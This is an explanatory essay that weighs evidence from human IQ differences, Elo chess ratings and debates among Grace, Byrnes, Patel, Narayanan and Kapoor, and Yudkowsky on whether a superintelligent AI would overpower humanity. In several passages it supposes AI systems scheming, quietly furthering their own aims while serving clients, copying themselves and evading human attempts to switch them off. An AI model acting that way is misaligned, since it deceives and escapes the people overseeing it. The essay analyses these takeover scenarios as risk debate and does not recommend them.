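# Does intelligence give an overwhelming advantage? Evidence from human differences and chess ratings

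## The question and the measures it relies on

The case that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity rests partly on the premise that intelligence gives an overwhelming advantage. According to this premise, an agent far more intelligent than its rivals will end up in control, even if the rivals start with more money, more allies, better legal standing and more force. Sceptics answer that the cleverest people do not run the world. The dispute depends partly on how much human beings differ in ability, and chess is relevant because its rating system measures the gap between a club player and a world champion.

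The question is whether an agent much more intelligent than another would end up in control, whatever resources the other had. Resources here are all advantages other than intelligence, such as money, allies, legal rights, position and force. Intelligence is an overwhelming advantage if a large lead in it decides the outcome even against an opponent with far greater resources. If it were merely useful, it could decide contests between agents with similar resources, but not those in which the less intelligent agent had far more.

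The argument for AI risk relies on the premise in its last step. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set the argument out in three steps before criticising it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-run prospects). First, if people build AI systems more capable than any human, those systems will probably pursue goals. Second, most of those goals will be very bad by human standards. Third, systems with bad goals will be able to take control of the future from humans, either quickly, through superior technology and scheming, or slowly, by accumulating power that their greater intelligence makes easier to get. Without the premise, a capable system with bad goals may still do a lot of damage, but the people around it could keep the means to stop it. Grace doubts the premise because she sees intelligence as one advantage among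 many. Two other critics, Müller and Cannon, give a shorter version of the argument, which Häggström (2021) defends against them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. In that version, the premise is the second half of a sentence saying that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, "and it would be out of human control".

### Three separate claims

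People who discuss the power of intelligence often run three claims together, and offer evidence for one as if it supported another:

1. Intelligence helps. Other things equal, the more intelligent agent does better.
2. The differences in intelligence that exist among humans produce large differences in outcome, such as wealth, office or discoveries.
3. A mind far beyond the human range would win against all of humanity.

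Hardly anyone disputes that intelligence helps, and Grace accepts this. The AI argument needs the claim that a mind far beyond the human range would have an overwhelming advantage. But nearly all the evidence is about humans competing with humans, because nobody has observed a contest between humans and such a mind.

Differences in intelligence among humans might matter little, yet a machine far more intelligent than any human might still win against humanity. This would happen if all humans were close together on the relevant scale, so that luck, money and connections outweighed the small gaps between them, while the gap between humans and the machine was many times larger. It is also possible that clever people far outperform everyone else, but that a single mind, however able, would lose to eight billion people who share their knowledge and hold all the weapons.

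The observation that geniuses do not rule the world bears directly on the claim about human outcomes. It bears on the claim about superhuman minds only if humans differ enough in intelligence for its effect to show. Sceptics cite the wide spread of chess ratings as evidence that they do.

### Intelligence, g, IQ and skill

Evidence can show whether intelligence gives an overwhelming advantage only if "intelligence" means something about thinking that a person could have in abundance and still lose. A popular definition from the computer scientists Legg and Hutter, quoted by Häggström, says instead that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Häggström argues that the case for AI risk needs no other kind of intelligence. He may be right, but if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the more intelligent agent wins more or less by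 definition, and there is no point in studying chess players or senators to find out.

Psychologists have a measure of roughly that kind. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. Charles Spearman discovered this pattern in 1904, and the common factor behind it is called general intelligence, or g. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found a general component in every one, accounting for around 40 per cent of people's differences in performance. The remainder comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, from skills specific to a single test, and from measurement error. g is a very solid statistical finding, but its cause is still unknown, as Deary and colleagues acknowledge.

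An IQ is a test score on a scale that puts the population mean at 100 and one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 per cent score above 130. The score gives a person's rank rather than an absolute amount of ability, so someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30 per cent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. On the normal curve that defines the scale, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and that is roughly nine times the number of people alive. Past that point there is nobody left to rank, so it is unclear what it would mean to say that a machine had an IQ of 1,000.

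Domain-specific skill is competence at one activity, such as chess or politics, whatever mix of talent, practice and knowledge produced it. A chess player may be strong because of high g, because of an early start and a good coach, or because of some combination of these, and we can't tell which from their skill alone.

### Correlation and slope

Much of the research on intelligence and success reports correlations. A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities move together, and its square is the proportion of variance they share. A slope is how much the outcome changes, on average, for each unit of difference in the predictor. The slope matters more in a contest between very unequal minds, and a correlation alone can be very misleading.

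In a hypothetical firm, each extra IQ point adds £1,000 to a salesperson's yearly sales. Everything else that affects sales (territory, contacts, charm, luck) varies independently of IQ and contributes a standard deviation of £30,000. The firm hires so selectively that its staff's IQs have a standard deviation of only 3 points. With sales measured in thousands of pounds, IQ contributes a variance of 3² = 9 and everything else contributes 30² = 900. IQ therefore explains 9/909, or about 1 per cent, of the variance in sales, and its correlation with sales is 0.10. Someone looking at the firm's figures might reasonably conclude that intelligence hardly matters in sales.

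If the firm instead hires from the whole population, where the standard deviation of IQ is 15, IQ contributes 15² = 225 to the variance. Its share rises to 225/1,125, or 20 per cent, and the correlation rises to 0.45, but the slope is still £1,000 a point. The correlation is weaker in the selective firm because of what statisticians call range restriction.

With the same invented numbers, if two salespeople differ by 3 IQ points and all the other influences follow bell curves, the cleverer one sells more in about 53 years out of 100, barely better than a coin toss. If they differ by 60 points, the cleverer one sells more in about 92 years out of 100.

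Deary and colleagues put the correlation between childhood test scores and later mortality at about 0.15 to 0.2, so the two share only 2 to 4 per cent of their variance. Yet a 15-point IQ advantage in youth goes with a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of death or serious illness over the following decades. Both figures describe the same association, but a reader who saw only the correlation would probably underrate it.

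We still can't infer a large hidden effect from a low correlation, because the correlation can also be low when the slope is tiny. For example, if each IQ point added £100 in sales, the correlation in the whole population would be 0.05. A slope measured between IQ 70 and IQ 130 also may not hold outside that range. It could flatten because the task leaves little room for further improvement, or it could steepen.

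### The Elo scale

Chess ratings have something that IQ lacks, which is that a gap between two players translates directly into a forecast of results. Arpad Elo, an American physics professor and chess organiser, designed the system for the United States Chess Federation, which has used it since 1960. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. The forecast takes the form of an expected score, a player's average points per game, with a win counting 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a player with a lead of d rating points, the usual formula is

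E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64. The other cases go the same way:

| Lead in points | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score | Ratio of the two players' expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.100 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

The formula follows from the Bradley–Terry model of contests, which *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) sets out. The model, in its simplest form, ignores draws and gives each player a positive number for strength. A player's chance of winning is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, so a player three times as strong as an opponent wins three games in four. The player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their strength, plus a constant. A gap of d points therefore corresponds to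 a strength ratio of 10^(d/400), and substituting that ratio into the chance of winning gives the formula. Because the scale is logarithmic, equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors, and each additional 400 points multiplies them by ten.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the probability of winning. A score of 0.75 could come from winning three quarters of the games and losing the rest, or from winning half and drawing half. Draws are common at high levels. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that equally rated players drew between 35 and 55 per cent of their games, and that stronger players drew more often.

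Berg also checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or higher, and it held up fairly well. The largest systematic error came from ignoring who moves first, since having the white pieces is worth about 35 rating points. Underdogs also scored slightly better than the formula implies. In nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, by contrast, the stronger program did better than its rating lead implied. Chess ratings describe contests in which both players start with the same pieces, and the first move is almost the only resource that one has and the other lacks.

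The forecast for very large leads depends on the choice of curve. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution. FIDE still uses tables based on that assumption, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula above as a close approximation to them. At a lead of 400 points the two differ little, with the tables giving 0.92 and the formula 0.91. At 800 points the weaker player is expected to score one point in a hundred games under the formula, but only about one in four hundred under the normal curve. Few games can show which is more accurate because, as Berg notes, the very best players seldom enter events with much weaker ones.

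### How ratings change, and what they can compare

After a game, a player's new rating is the old rating plus K times the difference between the actual score and the expected score. K controls how much weight recent results carry. FIDE (2023) sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400.

If a player rated 1800 meets one rated 2000, with K at 20 for both, the lower-rated player's expected score is 0.24. A win adds 20 × (1 − 0.24), or 15.2 points, to that player's rating, and the opponent loses the same amount. A draw adds 5.2 points and a loss subtracts 4.8. Players whose ratings are too low will keep scoring above expectation, so their ratings will rise until their actual scores match their expected scores. FIDE limits the effect of mismatches by treating any gap above 400 points as exactly 400, except for players rated 2650 or higher.

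The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any forecast. Elo called the numbers for any given level of play "entirely arbitrary" and said he had kept 2000 as the reference point for a strong club player because chess players were already used to it. A player rated 2800 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1400, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

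The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, and that prediction can be wrong. In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40 per cent of its distance from 2000, to repair a deflation that earlier rule changes had caused. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players* reports that the change affected about 350,000 people, as many as 85 per cent of all rated players. A player at 1000 moved to 1400, which cut the distance to 2000 from 1,000 points to 600. Under the rating formula, that player's expected score over a thousand games against a 2000-rated opponent rose from about 3 points to about 31, although nobody's skill had changed. Any argument that starts from the total width of the rating scale has to account for revisions of this size.

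Ratings also compare only players who are connected by games, either directly or through chains of shared opponents. Suppose two clubs never play outsiders and each starts its members at 1500. The best player in each may reach 1900 even if one club is far stronger than the other, and the ratings would not show the difference. Organisations with different pools of players give even the same person different ratings. In April 2018, the American player Tatev Abrahamyan had a FIDE rating of 2366 and a United States Chess Federation rating of 2473.

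Even within a connected pool, a single number can describe a player's skill only if skill is transitive, meaning that if Alice tends to beat Bob and Bob tends to beat Charlie, Alice also tends to beat Charlie. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule completely. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when results do not fit a single scale of skill, the ratings players settle at depend partly on who plays whom.

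## The case that intelligence is one advantage among many

The sceptical case rests mostly on arguments unrelated to chess. Grace points out that an AI system might start with little money and few allies, and that people might distrust it or discriminate against it. She knows of no reason to think that greater intelligence would eventually make up for these disadvantages. She still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

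### Clever creatures and clever people who are not in charge

If intelligence reliably led to control, more intelligent species would control less intelligent ones. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but they don't rule gnats, and Grace sees no obvious sense in which elephants have more control over their environment than gnats do. The example tells us little about who would win a conflict, because elephants and gnats rarely want the same thing. Still, it shows that a huge gap in intelligence can last for millions of years without the more intelligent species taking over. Humans are the obvious exception, and Grace devotes much of the case to explaining human success in some other way.

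The biggest differences in power among people do not seem to come from differences in intelligence. A head of state commands an army and a schoolteacher does not, and nobody would explain this by comparing their test scores. Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test, does not have major influence in the world. Grace also has the impression, which she admits is anecdotal, that people who produce impressive intellectual work don't have dramatically more successful personal lives than anyone else.

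She also points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that elected representatives are somewhat more intelligent than the public, though the two groups overlap a great deal. Both findings suggest that intelligence helps but isn't decisive. She cites the spread of chess ratings in reply to the objection that humans are too alike for the effect of intelligence to show.

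Grace argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it to make decisions should bring at least as much success as displaying it. But writers, actors, songwriters and comedians sometimes become very successful by displaying their cognitive skill to an audience, while scientists, engineers and programmers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become rich and famous. She concedes that this may only reflect which fields reward a few winners enormously. Software also fits her argument poorly, since several of the largest fortunes of the past fifty years belong to people who started out writing it.

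Most clever people are not trying to take over anything, which weakens all of these observations about people as evidence. Mensa is a social club, and a mathematician who wanted to govern would presumably have gone into politics. Sceptics can answer that many clever people do want money or office and still don't dominate either. But the argument for AI risk concerns a system that pursues power because its goals require it, and the average clever person is a poor guide to what such a system would achieve.

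### Alice and Bob

Introductions to AI risk often begin by claiming that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, and infer that something even more intelligent would dominate humans. Grace thinks this misidentifies the source of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and nearly any information. Bob has vastly more power, although Alice is much more intelligent.

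Much of the difference comes from shared knowledge. One person discovers very little in a lifetime, however clever they are, but people tell each other what they have found, so each generation can start where the last one stopped. Bob's comforts came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between her time and his. He doesn't have to understand what he has inherited, just as someone who buys a factory benefits from all the thinking that went into its design, including parts nobody wrote down.

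Bob also benefits from much better coordination. Alice can hope for at most an occasional meeting of several tribes, with some trade, whereas Bob's society has banks, instant messaging and the internet. Coordination matters separately from knowledge, since complete plans for a container ship would be useless to someone who couldn't get thousands of strangers to build and run it. Grace leaves open whether coordination should also be credited to past intelligence, but either way Bob's own intelligence explains almost none of his advantage.

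What Bob can do with this inheritance depends on what his society permits. His power depends heavily on whether he has a job, whether people listen to him, whether he is a citizen, and whether he is the president. Two people with the same abilities and access to libraries can therefore end up with very different amounts of power.

Among people who share the same stock of knowledge, the cleverest could still have a huge advantage. Grace thinks they don't, because geniuses today live much as people of average intelligence do. She bases this claim on the same casual observation as her remarks about Mensa, so it doesn't add independent support.

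Grace names *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, as the standard reference for this account of human success. Henrich argues that humans became dominant mainly by learning from one another and building up a culture that no individual could have invented. The timing of human history fits this argument. People lived in small bands with simple tools for most of the species' few hundred thousand years. Technology began to accumulate quickly only in the last several thousand years, and the industrial revolution then increased human power enormously within a few generations. Nobody has found a jump in innate intelligence that would account for either change.

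In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most of what we think of as human intelligence lies outside individual brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. If so, a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings, and so would a machine that improved only its own design.

Culture alone can't explain humans' advantage over chimpanzees, which have had just as long to accumulate knowledge but have accumulated very little. Something about human minds must have made accumulation possible. Grace suggests that the relevant difference may be an aptitude for communication rather than greater reasoning ability. This would explain why a modest change in the brain had enormous effects once but need not have them again. Even so, a cognitive difference between two species did end with one controlling the other's fate,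 though it took a very long time and worked through culture.

### What an AI system would need from society

If Grace is right, a machine with one human's intellect would, on its own, be about as powerful as a Stone Age genius. Grace describes what such a mind achieves as "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." To match a modern genius, the machine would need what that genius gets from society.

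An AI system could probably acquire much of what people know, since it can read most of what they have put on the internet. People also learn by copying habits, working alongside others and inheriting equipment, and Grace expects AI systems to be able to do the same if people give them the same options. She also guesses that AI systems will easily beat humans at extracting information from humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, she writes, they may be in an even better position to compete with humans than their individual intelligence alone would imply.

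This is a large concession. The comparison of Alice and Bob shows that culture and cooperation matter more than individual brainpower, but this is little reassurance if machines turn out to be better at absorbing culture and at cooperating. The remaining sceptical argument is that people could refuse to let AI systems own property, vote, sign contracts or hold positions of authority. A system without these would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics, however much it had learned.

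Grace applies this to a system somewhat cleverer than any person. Most people gain power by selling their labour and using the income to buy a share of what others produce. An AI system would probably sell its labour too, because that is worth more than building up knowledge in isolation. Society in general would then get its discoveries and its owners would get the payment, so the system itself might gain almost nothing. It could cheat a little, for instance by writing advertisements that satisfy the client while slightly furthering its own aims, but Grace thinks it would gain power slowly this way, if at all.

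AI systems are also hard to trust, because people do not understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave in a given case. An employer who can't check whether a worker is loyal has a reason to hire someone else, so an AI system that is only slightly more competent than the alternatives might not get the job.

Corporations pursue goals, can do things far beyond any individual's ability, have aims that differ from the public's, and seek power. Grace points out that the argument for AI risk seems to apply to them almost unchanged, yet most people regard the problems they cause as manageable. She lists some possible reasons for the difference, including that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and that they may not be clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. The first reason seems especially important, because a company that set out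 to harm everyone would need the cooperation of employees who are among the victims, while an AI system might not need such cooperation.

People may also be less careful about granting access than Grace's argument requires. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, points out that hospitals have been slow and cautious in adopting AI tools that predict sepsis. Those tools have to get past directors, committees and technical staff. But individual doctors just started asking ChatGPT about their patients, and in one study the group cites, 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The group concludes that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Letting a machine give advice is still far from giving it property or a vote, but it could gain a good deal of influence without anyone formally deciding to hand it over.

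### Why twice the intelligence does not buy twice the technology

Grace argues that an individual contributes almost nothing to the technology they use. Someone twice as clever as anyone else might contribute twice as much, which would still be almost nothing. They could probably earn more and buy a larger share of existing technology, but they would have the same phones and aeroplanes as everyone else. People who worry about a rapid takeover often picture a single system, somewhat cleverer than a human, quickly inventing weapons or machines somewhat better than ours. Grace thinks this confuses what a person does with what a society does.

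Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years. John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his cleverness, worked on it, but his joining "did not reduce it to an afternoon". Grace finds it plausible that the project would have taken twice as much labour without a few individuals. She thinks they were more likely to be people who ran things than people who did the science.

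Even someone far more productive than others can contribute little to a very large project. If a project needs 100,000 equally productive people for three years, and their contributions simply add up, replacing one of them with someone twice as productive would shorten it by about 16 minutes. Replacing one with someone a thousand times as productive would shorten it by about 11 days. That person would need 300 years to do the whole job alone.

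Contributions do not always add up, however. In a footnote, Grace imagines mathematical problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10. All of human society then can't solve a level 10 problem either, because adding more people who are stuck at level 9 doesn't help. The first machine to reach level 10 would be only slightly better than the best human mathematician, but it would surpass all of humanity at that task. How much a small lead in intelligence matters therefore depends largely on whether the abilities that bring power are more like digging a canal, where adding people helps, or more like finding a difficult proof, where the best single mind sets the limit. Some tasks, such as building a weapon, involve both kinds of ability.

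The arithmetic also assumes only one cleverer worker. Grace herself treats the total amount of machine thinking as an open question that the usual argument for AI risk ignores. She writes that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. In one possible future she describes, machine thought begins as a tiny fraction of the world's total and takes several decades to become most of it. People would then have a long time to learn how to deal with machines' attempts to grab power.

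### Steven Byrnes's reply

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Grace that points like these show at most that an AI capable of overpowering humanity might arrive somewhat later than people expect. He argued that even if humans achieve more in groups and are powerful when they have tools, AIs will eventually form groups too, and will use tools and invent new ones. He takes little comfort in the idea that a single AI would be weak once there is a society of trillions of them.

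Byrnes particularly emphasizes that AI systems can copy themselves. A human genius dies without leaving a duplicate, and raising and educating a person with even ordinary skills takes about twenty years. Once a capable AI system exists, anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of it. An AI that starts its own company also no longer has to persuade a suspicious human employer to trust it. It only needs to trust its colleagues, which might be copies of itself.

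This seems to be the best answer to the comparison of Alice and Bob. It applies Grace's explanation of human power to machines. In the example of the 100,000 workers, the relevant opponent becomes a second workforce, possibly larger and faster than the first, rather than one very clever recruit.

Two parts of Grace's argument still hold despite this objection. The first is that a workforce needs physical labor as well as minds. Most people on the Manhattan Project built and operated industrial plants, and copies of an AI system can't pour concrete without robots or people willing to do it for them. The second is about timing, since a society of AIs would have to develop inside a human society that owns the hardware and can still object. Byrnes gives this second point less weight than Grace does. He thinks the risk is serious whether AI capabilities grow quickly or slowly, and he isn't confident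 that slow growth would reduce it.

### Power instead of intelligence

Grace treats intelligence as a real advantage that other advantages can outweigh. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, suggests dropping intelligence from the analysis almost entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is poorly defined, especially in comparisons between species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They think the effects of AI depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Technology has enormously increased human power while human brains have stayed much the same. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI.

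Every advance in AI also helps the humans it is compared with, because they can use it as a tool. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, including AI, rather than our biology. Grace makes a similar point about art. An AI that produced pictures by itself would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use image generators.

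She thinks a single system has some advantages over a person with a tool, including convenience. Someone who can multiply large numbers mentally will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator. But she expects convenience to matter mostly for small, quick tasks. Mental multiplication might help a person buy cheaper groceries, while anybody can take a minute to get the calculator out for a major financial decision. Perhaps the same is true of AI, and people with good tools would keep up on the large, slow decisions where most power is at stake.

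A reader's comment beneath Grace's post objects that if AI is better and faster than a person, a pair of AIs should beat a pair made up of a person and an AI, making the person unnecessary. In chess, a human who overrules a much stronger program mostly makes its play worse. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that current AI models also use tools, including search engines and programs for running code, and argues that intelligence belongs to the whole combination of an individual and its tools. On that view, testing a model without its tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write anything down. The argument that tools make people formidable therefore applies to AI systems too.

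The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns limits outside the machine. AI does good or harm when people use it, and before a new capability can affect society, someone has to build a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. A cleverer computer would not fix that, because the obstacle is institutional. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI systems could not escape such limits by improving their own technical design.

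The AI Futures Project rejects both the claim that intelligence is too vague to compare and the argument from institutional limits. Against the first, it cites a half-joking 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same style of argument to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a long, thin snake can be larger than a person by length but smaller by weight, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both. The group also expects that a superintelligent system could help remove institutional limits, for example by influencing the bureaucracies that impose them.

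The jumbo jet example answers the complaint about definitions well, but it doesn't settle what a large difference in intelligence would achieve. As the sceptics argue, Mozart's superiority over a tree shrew owed a great deal to keyboards, musical notation, a father who taught music and patrons who paid for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human experts are already close to the limit of what anyone could do at these tasks, because so much depends on chance. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level, since new methods and exceptional people have often surpassed what looked like the best possible performance. Narayanan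 and Kapoor reply that the limit moves as data and training improve, and that people can improve too. If the best possible performance in politics and persuasion is only slightly better than the best human performance, a far more intelligent agent would have only a small edge in the activities by which people usually gain power.

### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that someone challenged him on a definition of intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the person pointed out, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If we define intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people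 in the world are not the most intelligent.

Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and the government gives the office a great deal of authority. Games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers removed nearly everything except strategic reasoning.

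Patel also distinguishes what intelligence does for individuals from what it does for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. But Britain had many people like Trevithick, and their work helped it build an empire and outcompete other states. Patel relies on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a nation's average IQ predicts its prosperity much better than a person's IQ predicts their income. Comparisons of national IQ are weak evidence, since prosperity also improves schooling and health, which raise test scores. Trevithick's story doesn't depend on those comparisons, and it fits Grace's point that most of the benefits of a discovery go to people other than the discoverer.

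Patel still sees reason for concern. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, though he doubts that training systems to be good at tasks like programming will give them much of either. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else the way successful companies ordinarily do, without any single AI outthinking the human race. This could leave people with very little control, as could a single brilliant AI that schemed against them.

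Readers of Patel's essay disputed what it inferred from the fact that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. One asked whether Trump would be more effective with ten extra IQ points, and whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Charisma, appetite for risk and desire for power clearly matter too, and the person who ranks highest on just one trait will rarely win a contest that rewards several, even if intelligence has a large effect. Another reader argued, much as Byrnes had, that a single AI is already a kind of collective because it can copy itself and share its memories.

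### Charlotte and David

A theoretical doubt underlies all these examples, and Grace explains it with two imaginary agents. Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more control over the world because he has more money, allies, rights and so on. One might expect Charlotte to be in charge eventually, based on either of two ideas about how control changes hands, and Grace questions both.

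One idea is that control leads to more control, so whoever has the larger share now will have an even larger share later. This is at least sometimes true, since rich people can invest and governments can tax. But if David has more control at the start, David benefits. In the case of AI, this effect would favour humanity, which begins with nearly all the control, and would work against us only after machines had somehow gained the larger share.

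The other idea is that intelligence outweighs having more control, so Charlotte gains on David even while he has more of everything else. The argument for AI risk depends on this idea if machines start out poor and without rights. It is also much harder to support with examples than the first, because people usually notice an intelligent person's success after that person has already acquired money and allies.

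Invented numbers can illustrate the two ideas. David starts with 1,000 units of control and Charlotte with 1. If his stock grows by 3 per cent a year and hers by 10 per cent because she makes better decisions, she overtakes him after about 105 years. If hers grows by only 4 per cent, it takes more than 700 years. Any lasting difference in growth rates will eventually overcome any head start, which is why a modest advantage can seem unstoppable in theory.

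But the calculation assumes that each growth rate is fixed and that David does nothing to stop Charlotte from catching up. If a larger stock earns a higher return, his 1,000 units may grow faster than her single unit despite her better decisions, and the gap will widen. He can also use his control against her by refusing to trade with her, denying her the right to own anything or, if she is a machine, switching her off. Charlotte would then have to use her intelligence before she had grown much, either to persuade David not to act or to keep him from noticing that he should.

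## The case that a large enough lead in intelligence wins

Grace's example doesn't specify how much more intelligent Charlotte is than David. People who expect a superintelligent machine to take control think the size of that gap matters more than anything else in the example. They think the people sceptics cite, from Mensa members to heads of state, are so close in intelligence that comparing them tells us very little about a large gap.

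### Yudkowsky's scale

The best-known version of this idea is in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He writes that in everyday life, intelligence seems to range from the "village idiot" to Einstein. For thinking about AI, he draws a line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the two humans very close together. The line continues far to the right of Einstein.

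Yudkowsky puts the two humans close together because their brains have the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either of theirs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with this placement when he saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be way off on the right.

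Yudkowsky extends the scale of intelligence past Einstein because he thinks the human brain, which evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, is badly designed for physics and other intellectual work. Even with trillions of synapses firing, people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person who slept eight hours a night could in theory have 5,760 of them a month. These examples suggest that much better minds are possible, but they don't show what such minds could do to an opponent, since computers have long been better than us at multiplication without gaining any power from it.

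If Yudkowsky's scale is right, observations of humans cover only a small part of the possible range. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose contests for control follow the Elo formula without draws, David's money and allies are worth 400 points, and the cleverest humans lead other people by 100. A clever, poor human would then be 300 points behind David and win about 15 per cent of the time. Anyone who had only watched humans would conclude that resources beat intelligence, which would be true among humans. But a machine with an intelligence lead of 1,200 points would be 800 points ahead even after subtracting the 400 for David's resources, and would win about 99 per cent of the time.

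This result assumes that every extra point of intelligence helps as much as the last. If intelligence stops helping after the first 300 points, the machine stays 100 points behind David and wins about 36 per cent of the time, however intelligent it becomes. Someone who has only seen leads of up to 100 points can't tell whether intelligence keeps helping or stops helping after 300 points. Yudkowsky's scale therefore weakens the sceptics' evidence from human affairs, but it isn't evidence that a large lead would win.

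There are also objections to the scale itself. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that this makes the step from dull to brilliant small for AI developers. The cleverest people may have better-made copies of the same design. The essay compares brains to a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same. A car with a broken part might barely move while its neighbour goes very fast, but the ease of replacing the part is little guide to how hard it is to build a rocket car. The same group's *The range of human intelligence* argues that the differences between humans are substantial compared with the range of intelligence below them, but it doesn't address how far the range above them extends.

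A more basic objection is that minds may not be rankable on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a very capable AI system may still fail at tasks that look obvious to us, and that excellence at one kind of task doesn't guarantee broad ability. If so, "how far beyond Einstein?" has no single answer, and the outcome of a struggle for control would depend on whether the system is good enough at the particular abilities that struggle requires.

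Yudkowsky has conceded part of the criticism. In 2025, when someone said that the idea of a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong, he agreed that he had underestimated it. He later explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from what seemed like one level to what seemed like the other. He added that even this had taken only about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, and he did not withdraw his claim about the space above Einstein. Others suggested that AI systems had spent years in the human range because developers trained them on human writing, or because vast knowledge made up for mediocre reasoning.

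AI taking years to pass through the human range gives governments and companies time to prepare, though they may not use it. If it had taken a few days, as some people once expected, nobody would have had time to react.

### The claim in its current form

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs defeat the best human players. The chapter on this conflict is titled "We'd Lose". A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the matchup as one superintelligence against all 8.3 billion people alive.

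Critics often ask exactly how the machine would win. *AI can win a conflict against us*, which also makes this case, compares the conflict to a chess game between a beginner and a grandmaster. The beginner can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. They can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because a beginner who could would be able to play them too.

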